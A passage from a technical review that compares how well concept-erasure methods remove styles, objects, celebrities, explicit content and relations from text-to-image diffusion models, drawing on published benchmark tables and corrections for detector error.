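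Dai and colleagues copied the scores of older methods from published tables, which do not always agree. They list SAeUron, the method that switches off sparse autoencoder features, at 95.8% unlearning accuracy on styles and 78.8% on objects. *Look But Don't Touch with Sparse Autoencoders for Unlearning in Diffusion Models* (2026) reports 87.2% on objects. The two papers differ even more on how many styles survive the erasure of an object, 95.6% against 74.1%. A difference of a few points between methods from different papers therefore means little.

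In other recent tests, both styles and objects were erased almost completely, which leaves little room for a difference between them. In *Weeding Out Bad Seeds* (2026), two existing methods, ACE and Receler, reached 100% unlearning accuracy on all ten target styles, measured on 5,000 images per style. *Unlearning at the Starting Line* (2026) tested objects on SD-Turbo, a model that generates an image in a single step, using prompts that contained only the object's name. A classifier recognised the ten target objects in 83.18% of the unedited model's images, and in at most 0.40% after any of the edits.

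### Celebrities and fictional characters

UnlearnCanvas contains no named people. In *Holistic Unlearning Benchmark*, Moon, Lee and colleagues (2024) tested ten celebrities, ten artists' styles, ten pieces of intellectual property and three kinds of explicit content (nudity, violence and disturbing images). The intellectual property is all fictional characters, such as Mario and Pikachu. The researchers left out ordinary objects because they thought few people would want to erase something as general as a car.

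Moon and colleagues applied seven erasure methods to Stable Diffusion 1.5. For each target, a language model wrote about 10,000 prompts that place it in a scene, such as Pikachu in a knight's armour. Three of the methods have not come up earlier in this report. Safe Latent Diffusion steers each denoising step away from the target and leaves the weights unchanged, Selective Amnesia trains the model to draw a substitute, and Receler adds a small trained eraser to the model.

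The unedited model produced the target in 63% of images for celebrities, 64% for styles, 68% for characters and 65% for explicit content, so all four kinds of target start from nearly the same level. The next table shows what percentage of these images each edit eliminated, calculated by applying Ren and colleagues' formula to Moon and colleagues' figures.

| Method | Celebrities | Characters | Artists' styles | Explicit content |
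|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Latent Diffusion | 98 | 49 | 67 | 48 |
| Concept Ablation | 96 | 52 | 35 | 32 |
| ESD | 86 | 93 | 85 | 47 |
| UCE | 100 | 95 | 43 | 7 |
| Selective Amnesia | 100 | 76 | 69 | 49 |
| Receler | 99 | 96 | 94 | 58 |
| MACE | 100 | 93 | 69 | 47 |

Here styles are harder to erase than entities. All seven methods did better on celebrities than on styles, though ESD did only barely better, and all but Safe Latent Diffusion did better on characters than on styles. The differences between celebrities and styles were largest for Concept Ablation and UCE. UCE removed almost every celebrity, but 36% of its images still had the style it was supposed to erase.

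The low scores for explicit content cannot be compared fairly with the scores for celebrities, characters and styles. Prompts for those three name the target, but many of the prompts for violence describe a violent scene, such as a city under bombardment, without using the word. Moon and colleagues also erased all three kinds of explicit content with a single edit, but used a separate edit for each celebrity, character and style. They suspect that explicit content is hard to erase because so many different words are connected with it.

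Translating the prompt can weaken an edit. Moon and colleagues translated 1,000 prompts for each target into five European languages. After Concept Ablation, celebrities appeared in 2.2% of images from the English prompts and 12.8% from the translations, even though a celebrity's name is normally the same in these languages. With UCE, the rate was 0.1% for both.

### Why the benchmarks disagree about styles

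Most early methods erased styles more easily than objects in UnlearnCanvas, but styles were harder to erase than celebrities and characters in the Holistic Unlearning Benchmark. Celebrities and characters may be easier targets than ordinary objects. A name like "Pikachu" has one meaning, while a model can draw a dog in response to many words. The results may also differ because the two benchmarks define style differently.

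Each style in UnlearnCanvas is a filter that changes every photograph in much the same way, whatever its subject, so a classifier can recognise it easily. Zhang and colleagues' classifier correctly identified the style of 98.8% of the images their model generated. They also tried the same approach with WikiArt, a collection of real paintings. A classifier trained on WikiArt identified the artist of 85.4% of real test paintings, but only 41.2% of the images from a version of Stable Diffusion 1.5 trained on the collection. The classifier's own mistakes explain some of the misidentified images, but the drop from 85.4% suggests that the model often failed to imitate the artist. If researchers measured unlearning accuracy with these images, even the unedited model would score 58.8%.

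The styles in the Holistic Unlearning Benchmark belong to real artists, and the prompts mix style with subject matter. Moon and colleagues had the language model list recurring subjects in each artist's work and leave out techniques such as brushwork. One of the resulting prompts for Édouard Manet's style describes Manet himself sitting at a café. A vision-language model compared the edited model's picture with three reference images and classified Manet's style as still present, partly because of the man's beard and the garden setting. An edit that removed an artist's brushwork but left the subjects alone could therefore look like a failure.

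This may be why Andy Warhol was the hardest of the ten artists for all seven methods to erase, since many people know him as much for his soup cans and portraits of film stars as for his technique. Van Gogh, the usual example in erasure research, was the easiest for ESD, UCE and Concept Ablation. UCE removed 64% of the Van Gogh images but only 16% of the Warhol images. A study that tests only Van Gogh probably makes style erasure look easier than it is.

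The detectors also differ in accuracy. For celebrities, Moon and colleagues used a face detector with a reported accuracy of 98%. For styles and characters, they used the vision-language model and checked it on separate sets of images. It recognised 82.5% of styles and wrongly reported the target style in 4.7% of other images. For characters, the figures were 83.2% and 1.5%.

The effect of such errors is easy to calculate. Let $p$ be the true share of images that contain the target, $t$ the share of those images that the detector recognises, and $f$ the share of the remaining images in which it wrongly reports the target. The detection rate is then

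$$d = t\,p + f\,(1-p)$$

and the share of target images that the edit eliminated is

$$1-\frac{p_{\text{after}}}{p_{\text{before}}} = 1-\frac{d_{\text{after}}-f}{d_{\text{before}}-f}$$

The value of $t$ drops out, so missed styles do not distort the result as long as the detector misses them equally often before and after the edit, but false alarms do distort it. This correction raises UCE's score from 43% to 47% on styles and from 95% to 97% on characters, so detector errors of this size cannot explain the gap between styles and characters. Detector errors do matter when little of the target is left. After Receler, the detector found the target style in 3.8% of images, which is below its false-alarm rate, so possibly none of those images had the style.

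The correction assumes that the detector's error rates on the images used to check it also hold for the images being evaluated, which is uncertain. The check for styles used artistic movements, such as Impressionism and ukiyo-e, rather than individual artists. Accuracy also depended on the vision-language model, with one recognising 92% of Expressionist images and another only 57.5%.

Many papers make the comparison harder still by measuring styles and objects differently. Sun and colleagues report the percentage of images in which CLIP still recognises an erased object, but for styles they report the CLIP score. Concept Ablation clearly failed on objects in their tests, since CLIP still recognised the target in 97.7% of images. On Van Gogh, Concept Ablation had a CLIP score of 25.0 and ESD had 20.1. ESD evidently removed more of the style, but we can't tell what share either method removed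 because the style results include no score for the unedited model. Even a perfect edit would not reduce the score to zero, because the prompt asks for "a painting in the style of" the artist, and any painting partly matches that.

There is less evidence for logos. The Holistic Unlearning Benchmark includes none. The *EMMA* benchmark includes some, but the unedited model already fails to draw a named logo more than half the time, while it rarely fails on a named object. An erasure score of 80% would therefore mean that an edit had removed about half of the recognisable logos, but almost four fifths of the recognisable objects.

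### Damage to neighbouring concepts

When the prompt names the target, good methods now erase styles, objects and people almost completely, so the larger differences are in what else the model loses. Here too, no ranking of styles and objects holds for every method. In UnlearnCanvas, ESD and UCE damaged other objects more than other styles, but in Lee and colleagues' results, MACE, RECE and both versions of their own method damaged other styles more. The test has 50 styles and only 20 objects, so a style may have more close neighbours.

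Moon and colleagues tested whether erasing a target also damaged closely related concepts. For each target, they took the 100 words in the dictionary database WordNet most similar to it according to CLIP, generated ten images per word and checked whether each image showed what the word named. On average, the edited models produced 58% as many correct images as the unedited model after erasing a celebrity, 67% after erasing a style and 71% after erasing a character. Although celebrities were the easiest of these targets to erase, erasing one reduced the number of correct images more than erasing a character did with all seven methods, and more than erasing a style did with six of them.

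UCE appears more precise on styles than on celebrities partly because it erases styles less completely. After erasing a style, it kept 99.7% of the correct images of neighbouring concepts but had removed less than half of the target. After erasing a celebrity almost completely, it kept 77%.

Erasing one concept can also damage others that resemble it, even if only in colour. The unedited model drew Minnie Mouse in nine out of ten images, but in none after ESD, UCE, Receler or MACE had erased Mickey Mouse. Erasing Pikachu reduced the number of recognisable bananas, which share little with the character except their colour, from eight out of ten to two with ESD and one with Receler, while MACE's bananas had the wrong colour. When ESD erased Van Gogh, the number of successful Renoirs fell from nine out of ten to one, but with UCE it stayed at nine. Ten images are too few for a precise estimate,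 but enough to show that a drop from nine to zero is not due to chance.

Erasing many celebrities at once is harder. Sun and colleagues erased 10, 50 and 100 celebrities, and used another 100 to measure the damage to celebrities the model should have kept. In each cell of the table, the first figure is the percentage of images in which a face detector still recognised an erased celebrity, and the second is the percentage in which it recognised one who should have been kept. OCE is Sun and colleagues' method, which rotates the weight matrices.

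| Method | 10 erased | 50 erased | 100 erased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 94.4 / 97.5 | 97.1 / 97.5 | 99.2 / 97.5 |
| ESD | 9.8 / 34.9 | 26.2 / 34.5 | 18.8 / 24.2 |
| Concept Ablation | 25.5 / 87.3 | 1.9 / 32.3 | 0.8 / 11.1 |
| UCE | 2.5 / 90.9 | 38.9 / 88.3 | 58.7 / 76.8 |
| RECE | 0.3 / 80.0 | 0.0 / 36.2 | 0.0 / 21.8 |
| MACE | 1.9 / 96.7 | 3.8 / 93.2 | 8.0 / 91.6 |
| OCE | 0.6 / 96.9 | 2.7 / 95.9 | 3.4 / 94.4 |

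RECE erased all 100 celebrities, but it also mostly erased the other celebrities and lowered the CLIP score on everyday captions from 26.6 to 12.9. With UCE, more than half of the images of the 100 targets still showed the right face. MACE and OCE avoided both problems, which shows that large numbers of faces do not have to interfere with each other. However, the test is fairly easy. It uses five simple prompt templates, and the unedited model draws a recognisable target from them at least 94% of the time. With the more elaborate prompts in the Holistic Unlearning Benchmark, the same detector recognised the celebrity in only 63% of the unedited model's images.

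Adding an edit for a different kind of target can also harm a model's images of celebrities who weren't erased. Lee and colleagues started with a model from which SPEED, another method that calculates new weights directly, had erased 50 celebrities. They then gave it a text encoder edited to erase nudity. The detector still recognised only 3.6% of the erased celebrities, about the same as before, but recognition of the celebrities who weren't erased fell from 88.5% to 79.3%.

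The damage can vary as much within a kind as between kinds. *Critic-Guided Reinforcement Unlearning in Text-to-Image Diffusion* (2026) reports results for each of the 20 objects in UnlearnCanvas. Unlearning accuracy varied little, from 90% for jellyfish to 99% for horses, but in-domain retention ranged from 65% when the target was fish to 96% when it was rabbits. The paper's method also did more damage when it erased more, with retention averaging 75% for the five objects with the highest unlearning accuracy and 87% for the five with the lowest. An average over all 20 objects hides these differences, as does a test of only one or two.

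Surviving concepts can look worse after erasure even when the retention score is high. SalUn has the best cross-domain retention in the table for UnlearnCanvas, 99.6% after erasing an object. But in sample pictures from *Compensation-free Machine Unlearning in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models by Eliminating the Mutual Information* (2026), SalUn visibly degraded the Monet, Cartoon and Pop Art styles when used to erase jellyfish, and did not fully erase the jellyfish. The retention score can miss this damage because a classifier can distinguish even a poor imitation of Monet from the other styles on its list.

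## Does erasure still hold when the target is described but not named?

A user can ask for a dog without writing "dog", and Wei and colleagues built much of their benchmark, *EMMA*, around such prompts. It covers 206 target concepts: 79 everyday objects, 50 celebrities, 40 artists' styles, 7 classes of explicit or harmful content and 30 brand logos. The researchers erased these concepts from Stable Diffusion 1.4 with Concept Ablation, ESD, UCE and MACE, and from Stable Diffusion 2.1 with Forget-Me-Not.

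### From the name to a long description

EMMA has five kinds of prompt. The simplest contains the target's name, as in "an image of a cat". Another joins the name to a second word, as in "cutecat", and a third replaces it with a synonym or nickname, such as "kitten". Celebrities and artists have no synonym prompts because proper names rarely have synonyms. For the last two kinds, ChatGPT wrote a one-sentence description of the target without its name, then a more detailed version. The models generated 30 images for each prompt.

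Wei and colleagues checked whether the descriptions fit their targets by asking four native English speakers to match 94 of them to one of five concepts each. The volunteers were right every time for objects and logos, 93% of the time for celebrities and 80% of the time for styles.

The table shows the erasing scores, which are the percentage of images in which a classifier did not find the target.

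| Target and prompt | Unedited model | Concept Ablation | ESD | UCE | MACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects: name | 5.7 | 16.5 | 89.7 | 82.6 | 98.6 |
| Objects: synonym | 40.9 | 40.6 | 82.1 | 80.1 | 90.5 |
| Objects: short description | 29.3 | 25.7 | 67.6 | 78.0 | 76.4 |
| Objects: long description | 23.2 | 21.2 | 61.7 | 73.8 | 70.5 |
| Celebrities: name | 10.3 | 71.0 | 96.8 | 99.7 | 97.3 |
| Celebrities: short description | 96.0 | 90.7 | 99.2 | 99.7 | 97.9 |
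| Celebrities: long description | 92.5 | 89.2 | 97.9 | 99.7 | 97.6 |
| Styles: name | 32.2 | 86.4 | 98.3 | 95.3 | 96.4 |
| Styles: short description | 81.4 | 86.5 | 93.5 | 91.6 | 88.4 |
| Styles: long description | 89.1 | 91.3 | 95.5 | 94.0 | 93.1 |
| Explicit content: name | 47.1 | 59.5 | 80.5 | 62.4 | 81.4 |
| Explicit content: synonym | 56.7 | 68.3 | 80.5 | 58.2 | 68.3 |
| Explicit content: short description | 75.3 | 77.9 | 83.0 | 78.2 | 79.1 |
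| Explicit content: long description | 60.6 | 66.0 | 70.7 | 66.7 | 65.5 |
| Logos: name | 57.3 | 72.7 | 90.1 | 93.6 | 89.8 |
| Logos: synonym | 84.8 | 85.7 | 92.9 | 94.6 | 94.2 |
| Logos: short description | 80.0 | 80.4 | 85.3 | 86.2 | 86.9 |
| Logos: long description | 84.2 | 82.4 | 89.2 | 88.5 | 89.5 |

Forget-Me-Not did not erase objects even by name. It scored 5.8, compared with 7.3 for the unedited Stable Diffusion 2.1.

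These scores drop most for objects: when a long description replaces the name, ESD and MACE each lose 28 points and UCE loses 9. Scores for styles drop by at most 3 points, and those for celebrities don't drop. But the unedited model can rarely draw the right person from a description, and it has the same trouble, to a lesser degree, with styles and logos.

Ren and colleagues' formula corrects these scores for what the unedited model could not draw. Each cell in the next table shows the percentage of target images that the edit eliminated, first when the prompt named the target and then when it gave a long description instead.

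| Target | ESD | UCE | MACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 89 / 50 | 82 / 66 | 99 / 62 |
| Celebrities | 96 / 72 | 100 / 96 | 97 / 68 |
| Styles | 97 / 59 | 93 / 45 | 95 / 37 |
| Explicit content | 63 / 26 | 29 / 15 | 65 / 12 |
| Logos | 77 / 32 | 85 / 27 | 76 / 34 |

After this correction, erasure rates fall the most for styles and logos, by an average of 48 points each over the three methods, compared with about 31 for objects. MACE removed 95% of an artist's style when the prompt named the artist, but only 37% when it described the style. Users would still see the target most often when it is an object, though. After ESD, the object appeared in 38% of images from long descriptions, compared with 4.5% for the style.

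Some of these percentages are based on few images, so classifier errors matter. The artist's style appeared in only 10.9% of the unedited model's images from long descriptions. But after ESD, the classifier reported the style in just 1.7% of images from prompts with the artist's name, so its false-alarm rate on such images can hardly be higher than that. Correcting for a 1.7% false-alarm rate would raise MACE's 37% only to 43%.

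The celebrity figures are less reliable. Described celebrities appeared in 4.0% of images from short descriptions before Concept Ablation and in 9.3% afterwards. There is no obvious reason why erasing a person should make that person appear more often. Chance is an unlikely explanation, since each figure is based on 7,500 images. The face detector may make more mistakes on the edited model's images.

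The object classifier was also less accurate on images from edited models. Wei and colleagues compared its labels with labels assigned by people, on a scale where 1 means complete agreement. Agreement was 0.97 for images from the unedited model but averaged 0.68 for images from three edited models. These scores cover every object in the picture, so they don't show how often the classifier was wrong about the target.

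### Why other words still work

A description can recover an erased concept because an edit changes the model's response to certain words, and other words can lead to the same image. UCE, for example, redirects the vector for "dog". A prompt about a loyal companion with a wagging tail doesn't contain that vector, so its words pass through the edited matrices almost as before. Textual inversion can also get around an edit by finding an input that the edit did not cover.

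An edit spreads to words whose vectors are close to the target's, but these are not always the words closest in meaning. Xue, Moroshko and colleagues (2025), in *CRCE*, measured how close other words are to "dog" in CLIP's text encoder, where 1 means two vectors point in the same direction. "Cat" scored 0.91 and "pig" 0.89, but "guide dog" scored 0.85 and "hound" 0.84. An edit broad enough to cover "hound" would therefore probably reach "cat" and "pig" first.

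The target also corresponds to more than one text vector. In *Unlearn in Context*, Pham, Truong and colleagues (2026) added random noise to the text vectors for "a photo of church" and gave the result to an unedited model. A classifier placed "church" among its top five guesses for 91% of the images at a noise level of 0.3, and for 4% at 0.8. An edit that changes the model's response to one vector can therefore leave many nearby vectors that still produce a church.

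### Does the description supply the concept's parts?

A long description might contain so much of the target that the model can assemble it from parts it was supposed to keep. Fur, four legs and a tail also belong to wolves and foxes, so no edit should remove them. If the model builds a dog from these parts, that does not show that it still has a separate concept of a dog. This objection is stronger for targets whose prompts specify more of the picture.

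There is good evidence that the model supplies most of the picture when a prompt describes a fictional character without naming it. *Fantastic Copyrighted Beasts and How (Not) to Generate Them* (He, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested 50 characters on unedited models. Two generic keywords, "videogame" and "plumber", were enough to produce Mario consistently. Neither mentions his cap, his moustache or the colours of his clothes, so those details must have come from the model.

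With one of the models, Playground v2.5, He and colleagues also tried descriptions of about 60 words that left out the name. These produced about 48% of the characters, compared with about 60% for the names. A list of 20 keywords did better than the descriptions when they chose words that often appear with the character's name in the captions of LAION, a large collection of web images. If the model were assembling the character from parts, a full description of its appearance should have worked better than associated words.

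A dog is a less clear case. EMMA's description of a dog mentions loyalty, energy and playfulness, but the only body part is a wagging tail. The model has to supply the snout, ears and proportions, although it could take some of them from what it knows about wolves. The short description of an apple is a better test because it mentions a commonly eaten fruit with smooth skin and a core with seeds, which fits a pear just as well. Wei and colleagues report that Concept Ablation, ESD, UCE and MACE all erased apples by name but failed when the prompts used descriptions instead. If an edited model draws an apple from words that also fit a pear, it has probably kept a link between those words and apples.

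The objection is weakest for faces, because a few sentences can hardly specify an individual face. EMMA describes celebrities mostly by their roles, careers and personalities, so if a description produces the right face, that face must be stored in the model. But the unedited model rarely draws the right face from a description, so a failure to draw it after the edit is little evidence that the face was erased. In EMMA's example, the comedian Aziz Ansari, most methods left no recognisable trace of him with any of the prompts.

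The objection is strongest for brushwork. A description that asks for thick paint and vibrating colours specifies much of what makes a picture look like a Van Gogh, so a model that retained nothing of his work could still follow it using what it learned from other painters. The description of Monet's style, with its outdoor scenes and separate touches of pure colour, also fits his fellow Impressionist Camille Pissarro. That may be why the volunteers did worse on styles than on objects. When Monet was the target, the descriptions brought back some features of his style, although most of the edited models could no longer imitate Pissarro. To pass this test perfectly, an edit might have to damage the model's ability to imitate Impressionism in general.

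Logos are simple enough that a model might be able to draw one just by following a description. For Lexus, the logo was visible with the short description, which mentions only a chrome L on a steering wheel, but ambiguous with the long one, which adds the oval frame and the shape of the grille. We would expect the opposite if the model were assembling the logo from its parts, though this is only one example.

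### "Starry night" after Van Gogh

A prompt can also evoke a style by naming only a subject, without describing any brushwork. In *Erasing with Precision*, Fuchi and Takagi (2025) used SPM to erase "Van Gogh style" from Stable Diffusion 1.4, then asked for a painting of a starry night and still got one in Van Gogh's style. They attribute this to how often "Starry Night" appears together with his style. But *The Starry Night* is also one of his best-known paintings, so the model may have retained that painting without retaining his style in general.

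Fuchi and Takagi then tested 11 methods on 18 concepts, using prompts that evoke the target without naming it. Their score compares the edited model's picture with the unedited model's and is zero if the target is still there. A score near 1 means the target is gone and the rest of the picture is much the same. The average scores across the 11 methods were 0.29 for styles, 0.45 for objects, 0.58 for copyrighted characters and logos, and 0.60 for celebrities.

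These results seem to contradict EMMA's uncorrected scores, in which erasure works much better on described styles than on described objects. The difference probably comes from the choice of prompts. Fuchi and Takagi mostly selected prompts that had produced the target in the unedited model, whereas many of EMMA's descriptions never did. When EMMA's scores are corrected for this, UCE and MACE also remove a smaller share of described styles than of described objects.

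However, the scoring method may make style erasure look weaker than it is. Removing a celebrity can leave the rest of the picture unchanged, but removing a style changes every part of it, so even a successful edit makes the two pictures less alike. The test also used only four styles, with five images per prompt.

### Giving the edit more than one word

If an edit fails because it covers only one word, it can be extended to other expressions for the target. Xue and colleagues do this with Coreference-Retention Concept Erasure (CRCE). For each of 20 objects, 15 fictional characters and 15 celebrities, a language model lists 15 other expressions to erase and 15 similar concepts to keep. For "horse", the list includes "stallion" and "pony" to erase and "mule" and "zebra" to keep. The language model also outputs a confidence level for each item, which determines its weight, from 0.2 to 1.

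CRCE adds two terms to ESD's training objective:

$$L = L_{\text{ESD}} + \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} w_i\,\|\epsilon_{\text{new}}(c_i)-\epsilon_{\text{target}}\|^2 + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} w_j\,\|\epsilon_{\text{new}}(r_j)-\epsilon(r_j)\|^2$$

Here $c_i$ are other expressions for the target, $r_j$ are concepts to keep, and $w$ are the weights. $\epsilon_{\text{target}}$ is the prediction that ESD trains the model to make for the target's name. The first sum trains the model to treat "stallion" as ESD treats "horse", and the second keeps its predictions for "mule" unchanged.

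Xue and colleagues trained on ten of the expressions for each target and tested on the other five. The table shows, in percent, how often the target appeared with these unseen expressions and how often the model could still draw similar concepts not used in training.

| Kind of target | Target appears: unedited | ESD | CRCE | Similar concepts kept: unedited | ESD | CRCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
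| Objects | 91.6 | 39.9 | 26.3 | 80.6 | 69.9 | 79.6 |
| Characters | 30.1 | 7.7 | 7.5 | 86.8 | 71.2 | 80.3 |
| Celebrities | 17.9 | 10.8 | 1.3 | 93.2 | 68.4 | 87.0 |

Erasure improved most for celebrities and hardly at all for characters, but CRCE did less damage than ESD to similar concepts of all three kinds. The figure for objects is probably optimistic, because Xue and colleagues tried 16 combinations of $M$ and $N$ and chose the one with the lowest rate, 26%. Eleven of the other 15 gave rates between 31% and 38%, slightly better than ESD, and four gave rates between 48% and 56%, worse than ESD. Many of the expressions for objects are subtypes that contain the name, such as "wild horse", so they are closer to the subclass tests in the benchmark SEE than to EMMA's descriptions.

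CRCE did not test styles. It can also erase too much when an expression refers to something the target shares with another concept. For example, the list of expressions for the Joker included "Gotham City antagonist", and after training on that list, the model could no longer draw Batman.

Pham and colleagues keep the name but vary the sentence around it, which they call diversified unlearning. For methods such as ESD, they pair a target prompt such as "Henry Cavill waving" with an anchor prompt such as "a man waving", so that the two differ only in the target. For UCE, they instead mix a little of the vectors for related phrases, such as "an actor", into the target's own vector. In a test that erased five objects with ESD, the shared context helped preserve other objects but made erasure less complete. With varied prompts but no matching anchors, the targets were missing from the classifier's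 top five guesses in 96% of images, but other objects remained in the top five in only 48%. With matched pairs, the figures were 82% and 91%.

The next table shows scores before and after Pham and colleagues added their technique to five existing methods. Two of these, AP and AGE (Adaptive Guided Erasure), are by Bui and colleagues. For celebrities and Mario, a vision-language model rated the resemblance to the target from 0 to 100. For nudity, the scores count the exposed body parts that a detector found in images generated from the I2P prompts. Lower scores are better throughout.

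| Method | Ten celebrities, named | Mario, all prompts | Mario, not named | Nudity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 11.8 → 5.5 | 16.3 → 13.5 | 48.5 → 59.1 | 377 → 212 |
| UCE | 4.5 → 2.8 | 21.8 → 26.6 | 77.3 → 84.6 | 253 → 196 |
| AP | 13.6 → 6.1 | 12.7 → 8.6 | 38.1 → 33.8 | 355 → 172 |
| AGE | 18.8 → 12.6 | 11.0 → 6.0 | 15.4 → 9.4 | 300 → 244 |
| ACE | 29.5 → 13.5 | 0.3 → 1.1 | 1.4 → 5.3 | 39 → 26 |

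All five methods improved on celebrities and nudity, but three got worse on Mario when the prompt left out his name. This is unsurprising because the training prompts always contain the name, so training mainly makes the edit work in more sentences that contain it. The Mario test also relies on one detailed description of his appearance and fictional world, so it is open to the objection about parts.

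Diversified unlearning raised ESD's success rate on five objects from 64% to 86% when prompts placed the object in a scene, but lowered it from 93% to 69% when prompts gave little more than the object's name.

Pham and colleagues tested only one artist's style, Kelly McKernan's, always by name, and found little change in erasure. They suggest their training prompts may be the reason. One prompt was for a fox with a bushy tail in McKernan's style. McKernan never painted that subject, so the model may produce only a weak version of the style for the edit to work on.

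Varied wording is a problem for newer models too. *OPSD-Erase* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) erased cats from Z-Image, a flow-based model, using 1,000 English training prompts. After an edit modelled on ESD, cats appeared in 14% of images from prompts like those in training, but in 52% when the vocabulary and sentence structure changed. The paper's own method, which trains the model on the intermediate images it produces itself, kept both rates below 1%. Half of the reworded prompts were in Chinese, so much of the increase may come from translation. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, where all the prompts were in English, rewording made none of the edits noticeably less effective.

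Adding more words to the target prompt helps erase only some concepts. In tests of *Obliviate* (2026), an erasure method for autoregressive image models, a simple target prompt worked best for the Coca-Cola logo, while a longer list of related terms worked better for explicit content.

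## Can an action or a relation be erased?

To erase a relation such as "the dog chases the man", an edit has to change what the participants do without removing the participants.

### A test for relational erasure

Whether other chases should survive depends on the request. A developer may want to erase only dogs chasing men, or chasing in general.

| Prompt | Target: a dog chasing a man | Target: any chase |
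|---|---|---|
| The dog chases the man | Gone | Gone |
| The man runs away from the dog | Gone | Gone |
| A dog, or a man | Kept | Kept |
| The dog stands beside the man | Kept | Kept |
| The man chases the dog | Kept | Gone |
| A police car chases a van | Kept | Gone |

If an edit targets "the dog chases the man", the prompt "the man runs away from the dog" tests whether it covers the scene or only the verb. If the aim is to erase only that scene, the most informative prompt is "the man chases the dog", because an edit that merely stops "dog", "man" and "chases" from appearing together would remove this scene too. If the target disappears and the role-swapped scene remains, the edit must depend on who chases whom.

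This check works only if the unedited model draws the two scenes differently. It also needs a relation with distinct roles, since swapping two people who are kissing or fighting hardly changes the picture. Some benchmarks for unedited models already use similar swaps. *Revisiting Text-to-Image Evaluation with Gecko* (2024), for example, swaps the animals' actions in a prompt about a diving penguin and a swimming dolphin.

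### How well do unedited models draw relations?

A missing relation is weak evidence of erasure if the model could rarely draw it before the edit. Accuracy on spatial relations varies widely between models. The GenEval benchmark automatically checks whether a model places objects in the positions given in the prompt. *Nucleus-Image* (2026) reports that the model of that name gets the position right 85% of the time, Qwen-Image 76%, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large 34% and FLUX.1 Dev 22%. If researchers tried to erase such a relation from FLUX.1 Dev and measured success by the share of images without it, an edit that did nothing would score about 78%.

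GenEval checks only one simple relation per prompt. *SpatialReward* (2026) introduces a harder benchmark that also covers which way objects face and which one is in front.

Stable Diffusion 1.4, the usual model in erasure research, also has trouble with actions. *VerbDiff* (Cha, Lee and colleagues) ran a detector of human-object interactions on the model's images and on real photographs from HICO-DET, a dataset of such interactions. The real photographs scored only 26.5, so the detector is far from perfect, but the generated images scored 16.1, about 61% of that.

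Stable Diffusion's mistakes tend to favor relations that are more common in the data. For example, when the prompt asks for a person holding a backpack, it often draws a person wearing one. An uncommon relation may therefore be missing before any edit, while a common one may survive even if an edit removes the verb completely, because the participants alone can lead the model to draw it. A prompt that mentions a person and a bicycle, without the word "riding", may still produce a person riding a bicycle.

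The model used to judge the images can also be wrong. As described earlier, CLIP does little better than chance on spatial relations and verbs. In *Skews in the Phenomenon Space Hinder Generalization in Text-to-Image Generation* (2024), the vision-language model BLIP2 always identified objects that were in the picture, but it correctly reported absent ones as absent only 12.1% of the time. After a perfect edit, a model with that error rate would still report the target in about 88% of images.

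Positions are easier to check automatically. *Data-Driven Loss Functions for Inference-Time Optimization in Text-to-Image* (2025) compared an automatic check with a person's judgments. For images that should show three objects in two relations, the person judged both relations correct in 29% of images and the automatic check in 28%. With five objects and three relations, the figures were 7% and 10%. Position alone can't identify a chase, since a dog behind a man could be chasing him or just following him.

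### Attempts on image models

There is very little evidence on erasing relations from image models. Lu, Kriplani and colleagues say that their 2025 audit of erasure methods, one of the most thorough, does not cover verbs or relationships.

*GrOCE* edits the prompt without changing the model's weights. It builds a graph that links words with similar text vectors, finds the words most closely connected to the target, and deletes any word in the prompt that is strongly associated with them. Its sample pictures show the erasure of "run", "smile" and "violence".

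The only scores for actions come from a test that erased violence, shooting and pornography together from Stable Diffusion 1.4. The CLIP score fell from 29.2 to 19.3 for violence and from 27.4 to 16.2 for shooting. MACE did about as well on violence, at 19.4, but less well on shooting, at 20.5. These scores would also fall if the model stopped drawing people. The test measured damage to only one other concept, Hello Kitty, which has little to do with violence or shooting.

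GrOCE would probably fail the role-swap check. If it deletes "chases", then "the dog chases the man" and "the man chases the dog" both become prompts that just list a dog and a man. It could therefore suit a request to erase all chasing, but not a request to erase only one kind, such as a dog chasing a man.

*EraseAnything++* (Fan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared nine methods on Flux, using ten entities, ten abstractions (such as artistic styles) and ten relationships (such as kissing). Every method scored worse on relationships than on entities, but better than on abstractions. The paper's own method scored 12.4 for entities, 18.5 for relationships and 20.6 for abstractions (lower means better erasure).

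These scores do not show that relationships are harder to erase than entities. The paper calls them classification accuracies, but they look like CLIP scores multiplied by 100, and it gives none for the unedited model. If pictures of kissing already matched their prompts less well than pictures of footballs did, a score of 18.5 could reflect a smaller drop or just a different starting point. The damage to unrelated concepts is easier to see, because after UCE they scored only 17.6, while the erased relationships scored 18.9. The model therefore followed prompts for things it should have kept less well than prompts for things it was meant to erase.

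Jiang, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Erased, But Not Forgotten*, found that existing erasure methods on Flux all rely on reducing attention to the target's words. For a relation, the obvious word to target is the verb, but "chasing" is the same word in "a dog chasing a cat" and "a cat chasing a dog".

### Erasing one relation from CLIP

The most specific attempt so far edits CLIP rather than an image generator. In *Relationship-Aware Safety Unlearning for Multimodal LLMs*, Anilkumar, Vo and colleagues (2026) wanted to erase relations such as a child drinking wine while keeping the concepts of children, wine and drinking. They tested their method on a harmless relation, a child eating a hamburger, so that any loss would come from their edit rather than from CLIP's original training.

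They trained a small adapter with six loss terms:

$$L = L_3 + \alpha L_2 + \beta L_1 + \delta L_4 + \gamma L_c + \lambda L_{\text{adv}}$$

$L_3$ pushes pictures of a child eating a hamburger away from their captions, and $L_{\text{adv}}$ does the same for reworded captions. Three terms keep other pictures close to their captions. $L_1$ covers safe relations, such as eating with a different eater or food, or the child and the hamburger in some other relation. $L_2$ covers the child and the hamburger on their own, and $L_4$ covers unrelated concepts. $L_c$ keeps the edited model's behaviour close to the original's.

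The table shows the cosine similarity between pictures and captions before and after the edit.

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Target, reworded caption | 0.30 | −0.39 |
| Target, unusual setting | 0.25 | −0.24 |
| Target, unusual image style | 0.27 | −0.43 |
| One participant alone | 0.28 | 0.34 |
| New safe relation | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| New safe object | 0.29 | 0.30 |
| Unrelated relation | 0.32 | 0.28 |

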